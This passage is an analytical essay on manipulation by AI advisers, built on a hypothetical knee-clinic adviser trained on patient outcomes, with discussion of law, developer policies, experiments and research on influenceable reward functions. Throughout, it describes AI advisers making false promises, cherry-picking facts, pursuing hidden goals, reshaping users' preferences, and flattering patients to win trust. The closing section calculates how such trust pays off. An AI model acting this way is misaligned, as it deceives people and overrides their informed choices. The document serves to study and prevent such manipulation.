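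Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. The marketer with the baby advertisements fits neither category well. Covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed an AI changing their behavior may prompt them to say yes, and even a model's designers may not understand the strategy it has found.

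Some philosophers think that even people can manipulate without a deliberate plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne imagines a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The woman is trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several positions on software that lacks even unconscious aims. We could say that manipulation never needs intent, or that it always does and so software can't manipulate. We could also say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. Another option is to fault the designers for taking too little care to avoid it.

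*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post in the same series as Klenk's, focuses on influence that is not accidental, which fits an outcome reward better than the alternatives. No person planned the false promise, and the adviser may not have either, but it is not an accident, because training kept it for its effect on patients. Klenk's definition still requires a manipulator who aims at something. A reader who doubts that models have aims can apply it to the developer, who wanted recoveries and didn't check how the adviser was achieving them.

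### When manipulation helps

Carroll and colleagues' remaining question is about harm. They quote a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By that definition, the false promise doesn't harm a patient who recovers because of it. If manipulation were wrong only when it did harm, there would be no objection to lying to her.

Few philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people will think he did the right thing, but also that it would have been better to find another way. On this view, manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. Noggle presumes that manipulation is immoral but allows it in extreme situations.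 Other philosophers think it isn't wrong at all in some settings, such as drama and sport.

It is harder to explain what is wrong with helpful manipulation. One answer is that it damages autonomy, which is also why medical ethicists often think it invalidates a patient's consent. This answer is hard to apply to Irving, who is helping Tonya do what she had autonomously decided to do. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away anyone's autonomy, because its victims still make their own choices. She adds that much of it is benign, and that romance would be difficult without it.

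Renzo argues that a manipulator uses another person's ability to reason for his own goals. This applies even when his goal is her happiness, because he has decided that she will reach it and how, instead of leaving her free to choose. In the clinic, the adviser's goal is recovery because the developer rewarded recovery. Most patients share that goal, and the patient who prefers a stiff knee doesn't, but the false promise is the same whichever of them hears it.

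Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in a distinctive way. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right. If she is correct, the clinic should ask what its patients are entitled to, which most obviously, perhaps, includes an honest answer about the odds.

If manipulation counts against an action without always ruling it out, whether the action is justified depends partly on the alternatives. The false promise would be unjustified if clearer explanations could persuade as many patients, but the outcome reward gives the adviser no reason to try those explanations first.

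Good results also make manipulation harder to notice. The writer Sarah Skwire complains that critics of advertising see manipulation wherever poorer people buy things the critics wouldn't. The same bias can make people miss manipulation when they approve of the choice. A clinic that approves of surgery for type A patients will examine an adviser whose patients refuse it much more closely than one whose patients all agree.

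## How laws, developers and experiments identify manipulation by AI

Regulators and developers need a test for manipulation that they can apply to real systems, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition. Researchers need something they can count. Some tests are based on how an adviser influences people, others on what happens to those people, and a few on both. The choice of test matters for the clinic's false promise, which could pass a test based on average results even though the method is dishonest.

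### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and a system breaks it only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
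- Distortion: the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- Harm: this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

In its guidelines on prohibited practices (February 2025), the European Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly enough to cover a system that nobody designed to manipulate but that picked up manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming the rewards it gets from human feedback. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Act itself covers distortion that is an effect rather than an aim, so a developer can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant well.

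Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban can apply without any deceptive technique, but only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover an adviser that learned to push harder with elderly patients. It probably would not cover one that exploits only loneliness, which is not on the list.

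Persuasion remains lawful. The Commission describes it as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them free to choose, and says it may appeal to emotion. The Act's preamble also protects ordinary, lawful advertising and medical treatment that follows legal and professional standards, such as obtaining explicit consent. A clinic that made a false promise could not easily rely on this protection, because the promise would misinform the patient whose consent the clinic needs.

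The promise is clearly deceptive, and it changes decisions. Of every 1,000 type A patients, 850 choose surgery after honest advice and 975 after the false promise. Surgery fails for about 25 of the extra 125, but physiotherapy would have failed for about 62 of them. The Commission discusses a similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It concludes that significant harm is unlikely, because the benefits to users' health outweigh the temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, Article 5 probably doesn't ban the clinic's promise, although consumer law or the rules on medical consent might. The case is harder if surgery seriously injures a patient who would have refused it if she had known the odds, because other patients' recoveries don't obviously offset her injury.

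### Developers' rules for their own models

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also gives Claude a test, which is whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't, something has probably gone wrong. Separate honesty rules forbid white lies and conveying more confidence than Claude has.

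The false promise breaks the honesty rules no matter how many patients it helps. It also fails the disclosure test, because the adviser would undo the promise by admitting, "I told you surgery was certain to work because patients then agree to it." The plain advice passes easily, but the encouragement is a less clear case. Some patients would not mind learning that the adviser praised them because praised patients follow advice more often, and others would feel used.

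The disclosure test is quick to apply and catches methods that nobody has listed. But it depends on the model identifying why it chose its words, which a trained model may be unable to do. It also depends on what the model is comfortable disclosing, and training that rewards false promises could change that.

Under the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively. This may not cover the false promise, because recovery is the patient's goal as well as the adviser's. But OpenAI's honesty rules also say that, by default, the assistant should not mislead users, either with false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding, and that it should express uncertainty where warranted. These rules prohibit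 both the false promise and the selective facts about surgery.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that call for extra safeguards, and since September 2025 these have included harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework provides no test for whether a particular promise is acceptable. Making a promise that helps patients on average would not put a model at this level, but the 25-point rise in compliance would be relevant evidence, because the same ability could be used for harm.

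### Judging the process as well as the result

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. On this view, manipulation does process harm even if the outcome is good. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone follows sound nutritional advice and feeds a child a meal the child is allergic to.

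They focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer can't know in advance which user will ask, but it can inspect what its model says.

To make this practical, they break persuasion down into mechanisms and the model features that contribute to each:

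| Mechanism | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mimicry, claims to share the user's interests |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaking as "I", simulating emotion |
| Personalization | Remembering the user, adapting to their personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority, misrepresented identity |
| Manipulative strategies | Guarantees without support, threats, pressure to conform |
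| Changes to how choices appear | Defaults, decoys, cherry-picking |

Among these mechanisms, El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalization, because fitting a good argument to the listener is part of rational persuasion. They consider rapport riskier, because an AI that seems to care about a user may be giving a false impression. The clinic's false promise is an unsupported guarantee, so it does process harm even when the patient recovers. The selective facts are cherry-picking. The encouragement builds rapport, which makes it suspect but not necessarily manipulative.

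Developers can search transcripts for the items on a list like this and penalize them in training. But El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that real advice mixes the categories. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reported nine experimental studies that used this approach, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional food supplements. They rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

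About a third of the participants read static information cards that favored one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the other, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

The table is calculated from the counts in the paper. The first three rows cover only people who started on the side opposite the one being promoted.

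| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Invested bonus money in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money to try their chosen supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversation influenced people most in finance and least in health. This is only mildly reassuring for the knee clinic, because the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics.

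The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their policy views or acted on them. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction. These are correlations, however, and a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting.

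The 8.8% figure matters for an adviser rewarded for outcomes because it shows that a model with a goal can use manipulative tactics without being told to. In a further test with simulated users, such tactics appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model's task was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a side to promote, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate.

The reliability of these counts depends on the definitions and on the judge's accuracy, which was about 95% on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set. The definition of a false promise also requires the promised result to be highly unlikely. Surgery works for four in five type A patients, so the clinic's promise would not count, although it is false and El-Sayed and colleagues would call it a process harm.

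The studies don't show whether anyone's decision got worse, either. The cards were as one-sided as the model, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. There was also no correct answer, so someone who moved money into the riskier fund might have made a mistake or might have discovered that they liked taking risks.

### Advisers with hidden motives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional problems and to one of three advisers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant read three requests from a hypothetical user, such as someone who wants a fitness tracker within a budget, and rated four options for each. The researchers designed one option to suit the user and the others to be harmful in some way, like a tracker with a low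 purchase price but subscription fees that eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options again after a conversation of at least ten turns with their adviser.

A neutral adviser tried to help the user. A manipulative adviser had a hidden target. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third adviser had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

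| | Neutral | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The percentages are shares of decisions. The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3% for the hidden motive and 35.8% for the neutral adviser. Giving the adviser a list of tactics made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That is a little strong, because the adviser without the list was still told to influence people covertly and consider their psychological weaknesses.

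Most participants didn't object. In the financial group, 87% of those whose manipulative adviser had no list of tactics found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser. When researchers asked for general impressions, 13% of those whose manipulative adviser lacked the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser had it. Helpfulness ratings would therefore have missed most of the problem, and a developer who used them to check an adviser trained on outcomes could expect the same.

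This design is more informative than a measure of changed beliefs because it can show that advice made choices worse. But Sabour and colleagues set the standards for what counted as worse in each scenario. Those standards are convincing when a product breaks a stated budget, but less so for emotional problems, where the best option was the coping method that research associates with better mental health, and a participant might reasonably have preferred another. The figures for harmful moves also include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how many people the adviser talked out of a good choice. And a harmful move doesn't by itself prove manipulation, since the neutral adviser's users also moved to harmful options in 28% of financial decisions.

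### Belief change under hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports PUPPET, a study in which an AI's hidden incentive could be harmful or prosocial. The researchers recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Four of the six conditions combined one of the hidden incentives with personalized or generic advice, and in these the researchers gave the model manipulative tactics to use. The other two conditions, one with personalization and one without, had no hidden incentive.

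Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". Their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it covers all six conditions, including the two without a hidden incentive, and counts movement in either direction. The median change was close to zero. More usefully, Shen and colleagues report that people whose adviser had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief, though they don't state the comparison group.

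They then tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could predict how far people's beliefs moved. Eight of the nine scores they tried had almost no correlation with belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the participant's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change.

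Together with Google DeepMind's results, this is good evidence that measuring manipulative language is different from measuring changes in belief. A detector may identify manipulation correctly even if it can't predict belief change, since people often resist manipulation. Good arguments can also cause large changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and others, who found that models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with facts.

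The prosocial conditions resemble the clinic's false promise, because the adviser hides its aim and uses manipulative tactics for a good end. In a small sample of conversations, human raters scored all four conditions with a hidden incentive as far more manipulative than the two without one. They were judging the process, and they recognized the manipulation even when its aim was good. But the belief ratings can't show whether anyone was better off. A person who becomes more willing to use AI for emotional support may have learned something useful or been drawn into dependence.

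### The comparison with an informed choice

A shift in belief or behavior shows influence. To find out whether a decision got worse, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have chosen if someone with no stake in the result had given them full information.

In the variant of the knee clinic, one type A patient in five would choose physiotherapy even if she knew the odds. Without advice, that fifth chooses physiotherapy and the rest choose at random, so 40% of type A patients have surgery. With full independent information, 80% would. If 95% of type A patients follow the false promise and the other 5% choose as they would have without advice, 97% have surgery.

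A study that compared the promise only with no advice would find an effect of 57 percentage points. Adding a group of fully informed patients would show that 40 of those points raised the share choosing surgery to the level among informed patients, and the other 17 raised it beyond that level. An honest adviser who got 80% of patients to have surgery would also have a large effect, but none of it would be excess.

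But group averages can hide mistakes. An adviser might persuade exactly 80% of patients to have surgery, but the wrong 80%. Researchers could detect this by giving each patient the full information after the advice and letting her choose again before anything irreversible happens. If many patients reversed their choices, the advice had probably led them to choices they didn't want. But the original conversation might still affect how a patient interprets the new information, so the study would also need a separate group that received the information before the advice.

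Honest advisers can also lead people to worse decisions by mistake, so showing manipulation takes evidence of how the advice influenced the decision as well. A clinic could compare the transcript with hospital records and ask patients what chance of success they now expect. If patients who heard the promise put surgery's chance of success at 100% and those who heard plain advice put it at 80%, the clinic would have found the false belief as well as its effect on their decisions.

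None of the three experiments compares participants' responses with an informed choice. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group one-sided cards. Sabour and colleagues come closest, with a neutral adviser and a known best option. They explained the best options to participants afterward, but don't report asking them to choose again. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive at the end and asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but don't report asking them to rate their original belief again.

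The closest attempt that Shen and colleagues cite is DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and others. It compares how language models change people's political opinions with the results of deliberative polls, in which people study and discuss an issue before giving their views. Opinions tended to change in the same direction in both. This is a useful benchmark for politics, but it compares different groups of people, and there is no such poll for a patient choosing a treatment.

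The three experiments also gave their advisers a goal through written instructions, and none trained an adviser on what people did after hearing its advice. They show that a model with a hidden aim can change people's beliefs and, in Sabour and colleagues' scenarios, lead them to worse choices. They do not measure how often training on outcomes would produce such an adviser. The experiments that address this most directly, such as Williams and colleagues' work on user feedback, used simulated users.

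## Advice that changes what the user wants

Comparing advice with the informed choice someone would have made by her own standards shows whether it led her away from that choice, but advice can also change those standards. Suppose a patient would rather live with a stiff knee than have surgery, and the knee clinic's adviser spends several weeks talking to her about hiking and dancing. She has the operation, and a year later she can't understand how she was ever content to sit still. The adviser talked her out of the right choice by the standards she brought to the clinic, but did her a great favor by the standards she has now.

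Suppose she rates each treatment out of ten, allowing for the chance that it fails:

| | Her rating when she arrives | Her rating if her standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 6 | 3 |
| Surgery | 4 | 9 |

If a patient has physiotherapy, her standards stay the same and she rates the result 6. If the adviser persuades her to have surgery, her standards change and she rates the result 9. Rewarding the adviser for her eventual satisfaction therefore favors surgery. By her original standards she would rate surgery only 4, so the whole gain comes from changing her standards.

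### A decision process in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for cases like this. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores every step. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state *θ*, meaning anything about her that affects how she rates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R_θ*, and the AI's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another. From the point of view of *θ*, a policy *π* is worth

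EU_*θ*(*π*) = E[ sum over *t* from 0 to *H* − 1 of *R_θ*(*s_t*, *a_t*, *s_t*₊₁) ],

where *s_t* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a_t* is the AI's action, and *H* is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best from the point of view of every cognitive state the person could reach. The knee patient's problem is ambiguous in this sense.

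In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. His ratings are:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning typically score each step by the user's clicks at the time, so Bob's current self judges each step. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100*H* − 200 in total. Over two steps, the AI earns more by leaving him alone (20 against 0). Over three, it earns more by showing him conspiracy theories (100 against 30), and the advantage grows with every further step.

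A defender of this objective could say that Bob enjoys himself nearly all the time, so one bad step shouldn't decide the matter. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the ratings assumes that both Bobs use the same scale. If ordinary Bob knew that the ratings would be added up, he could block the change by rating it even lower. Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

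Adding up the ratings can even favor influencing a person when both her original and her influenced self would rather be left alone. In another of their examples, a person originally rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, she rates them 25 and 20. Leaving her alone for two steps gives a total of 10, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 25. The AI gains because its influence makes her give higher ratings. If a clinic rewarded its adviser for patients' satisfaction, an independent surgeon could not correct this gain, because the patients' higher ratings would be sincere.

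### Eight objectives

A developer has to decide whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self at each step | Changing people into easier raters can pay |
| Final reward | The last self, judging everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The first self, judging everything | It can lock in old preferences, or make the later self miserable |
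| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people develop further, and can still favor unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, if the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Some influence pays immediately, and planning suffers |
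| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct judge | Someone has to choose it, and pleasing it can still mean changing the person |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often only inaction passes |

If the person's initial self judges the results, the AI can't raise its score directly by changing the person's later ratings. This protects the patient who arrives at the clinic preferring physiotherapy, since she rates it 6 and surgery 4. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to pull him back if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will give the same answer. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants at the outset may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Methods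 that hold preferences fixed in training can have the same fault.

Judging the AI by what a person initially wanted doesn't even guarantee that it won't change the person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and then to remain one, although his later self rates every step −10.

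The argument for letting the final self judge is that people often judge better in hindsight. A clinic uses this objective if it asks patients a year later whether the treatment was worth it. For Bob, however, it removes the only penalty for influencing him, his initial −100. Even with a horizon of one step, leaving him alone earns 10 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, because he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges them. Carroll and colleagues say this objective resembles ordinary training on human feedback, in which raters score an answer after reading all of it. By then, flattery or an authoritative tone can already have changed their judgment.

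ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, starts from a condition called unambiguous desirability:

EU_*θ*(*π*) ≥ EU_*θ*(inaction) for every reachable *θ*.

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one where no other passing policy would be better for one of the user's selves without being worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every self prefers either career to staying undecided, so the AI may encourage either. The method never has to compare one self's ratings with another's.

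At the clinic, inaction means that the patient has physiotherapy, which her two selves rate 6 and 3. The adviser is not allowed to talk her into surgery, because her arriving self rates surgery 4 and physiotherapy 6. It can suggest a better exercise plan, which the two selves rate 7 and 4. This seems sensible, but for Bob and the would-be poet, inaction is the only policy that meets the condition. The condition also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could create. If the adviser could frighten a patient into opposing all treatment, that frightened self could veto honest advice that the patient would have welcomed. "Inaction" is also hard to define if the patient will ask another chatbot when this adviser stays silent.

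### How far ahead the adviser looks

Changing the horizon changes which kinds of influence increase the AI's total reward. In one example that Carroll and colleagues work out, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
|---|---|---|
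| 2 steps | 2 | −20 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the AI can't change what the user wants. With two to five steps, it can but gains nothing by doing so. With six to fifteen steps, it gains from changing the user's wants, and from sixteen onward the later losses outweigh the gains. Extending the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the user, and extending it further to twenty would remove that incentive.

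When the influence doesn't wear off, there may be no such upper limit. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after leaving it. They prove that under real-time reward, a long enough horizon always favors influence if the person's average rating afterward would be higher than the AI could achieve without changing her.

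Short horizons favor other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. This is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that looks far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also learn how to make people addicted. Likewise, if a clinic waits a year before asking patients for a rating, it discourages the adviser from making promises that patients will resent by then, but it also gives the adviser more time to change what they want.

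A system's horizon can also be longer than it looks. Suppose the clinic's adviser gives whichever answer has the highest predicted satisfaction a year later, and the clinic keeps retraining the prediction model on the results. Although the adviser considers only one answer at a time, this procedure converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole year if the predictions are accurate enough.

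### The same numbers for good and bad influence

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues give her the same ratings as Bob. While tired, Diana rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. After exercising, she rates being left alone −100 and being nudged 100, even when she imagines being tired again.

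Many people will think the trainer should nudge Diana, or at least that nudging her is far less objectionable than turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But an objective that depends only on the actions, the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so it can't get both right if the right answers differ.

One objection is that the numbers leave out things that matter, such as whether the theories Bob sees are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could record everything relevant in practice. They may be right, but a developer can improve on the ratings alone without recording everything. Recording whether the AI told the truth and how it brought about the change would separate many cases like Bob's from many like Diana's.

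Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err toward undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical. They support this with a handful of invented examples, using ratings they chose themselves. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another through changes in what they want without a theory of how to do it.

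### Asking her afterward

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist because he started as one could be preventing a legitimate change. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, much as political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it gained and uses power. Whether the new values are better is a separate and harder question, because the answer may depend on whether they are judged by the old values or the new ones.

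An obvious way to check a change is to ask the person afterward. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this kind of test for nudges, which they said should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes cases where people already have a clear preference, or want help with self-control, from cases where they would be content with either result or where the nudge itself produces the preference they judge it by. The knee patient is an example of the last kind.

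The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and changes what she cares about. Having a child is the standard example. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer for such experiences, since people might be happy with their choice either way. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a worse problem: people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Bob is a clear counterexample to relying on approval afterward, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he thinks the AI did the right thing.

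### Asking her beforehand

Asking for approval before the persuasion starts prevents the adviser from creating the approval it needs. By this test, the adviser should not try to change what the knee patient wants.

But on Paul's account, people facing a transformative experience can't know what they are accepting or refusing. The would-be poet would say yes and be miserable. The user of the therapy chatbot might refuse help in changing the thoughts that are harming him. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences partly for what they reveal. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* reproduces a passage in which this includes discovering how one's preferences evolve, even if the choice brings hardship. That could be a good reason for the patient to try surgery, but it doesn't entitle the adviser to make her want it.

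Pettigrew has a more systematic proposal for choosing when one's values will change. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, a person should take a weighted average of how her different selves value each option. Suppose the knee patient gives weight *w* to the self she would become after surgery, and that the two selves' ratings are comparable. Surgery is then worth

4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*.

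Physiotherapy leaves her standards unchanged, so it is worth 6. She should choose surgery if *w* is above 0.4. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to set the weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that if people reconsider their weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. A persuasive adviser could also raise *w* just by telling the patient that her future self matters more than her present one.

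Pettigrew also suggests a stricter test, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The cases of Bob and the poet would fail, but the clinic's false promise could pass even though the adviser lied. A patient with no firm view about surgery welcomes the advice beforehand because she believes the promise, and afterward because she has recovered.

A long series of small changes could also pass. Each month the adviser might make the patient slightly more willing to take medical risks, and she might approve of each change both before and after it. After two years she could want operations that would have horrified her at the start. Asking her original self about the whole series would catch this, but it would also bring back the problem of locking in old preferences.

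### Judging the process

In Ammann's examples, people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but most people will object only to what happened to Elsa.

Ammann suggests that the difference is how far the person directs the change, and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley, whose love of jazz comes from a video recommender, falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and a company that profits from viewing chose which videos to show.

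The result of this test would depend heavily on how the knee patient changed her mind, even though her ratings could be identical either way. She might have wondered whether she was too cautious, asked the adviser what life is like after surgery, and taken a month to think about it. Or the adviser might have raised the subject in every conversation until she gave in.

But self-direction can't be necessary for every legitimate change. Small children learn to share and to enjoy reading through a process they don't choose or control, and few people think their parents wrong them by it. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases for testing it. Requiring that people be able to turn back is also too strict as a general rule, because a patient may freely choose a life-changing operation that nobody can undo.

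A manipulative process can also leave the person in control at every step. Suppose the adviser lets the patient set the pace and reminds her that she can stop. It suggests she spend a Saturday with a walking group of former surgery patients. The invitation is honest, she enjoys the day, and she comes home wanting the operation. Training reinforced that suggestion because patients who meet the group tend to choose surgery. She directed everything else, but the adviser chose whom she met, and that choice changed her mind. The clinic could require the adviser to introduce her to people who chose each treatment, and have someone with no stake in her decision pick them.

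## Trust and deference as a means to the rewarded outcome

An adviser that has weeks to talk a patient into wanting surgery can also use that time to win her trust. Her trust is useful to the adviser whatever she wants, because it makes her more likely to follow later recommendations.

### What a patient's trust is worth

Suppose a patient brings the knee clinic's adviser twenty decisions over several years, each with the same odds as the choice between surgery and physiotherapy. Following honest advice adds 0.15 to her chance of success. If she follows 95% of the advice instead of 70%, the adviser's reward rises by

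0.15 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.0375

per consultation, or 0.75 over twenty. The adviser would therefore profit from giving up anything less than 0.75, once, to win that trust. An honest consultation earns only 0.705 on average, so the adviser could afford to ruin an entire one.

The adviser can also win trust more easily by telling patients what they want to hear. Suppose a type A patient hopes to avoid surgery. Honest advice would give her a 0.755 chance of success, allowing for the chance that she ignores it. The adviser instead tells her that her instinct is right and physiotherapy is best. She gladly follows this advice, and her chance of success falls to 0.50. If she then follows 95% of its advice, the adviser makes up the lost 0.255 within seven consultations.

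She may also come out ahead in the number of successful treatments, since the later advice is good. But she trusts the adviser because it agreed with her, and she will keep trusting it when a recommendation doesn't suit her.

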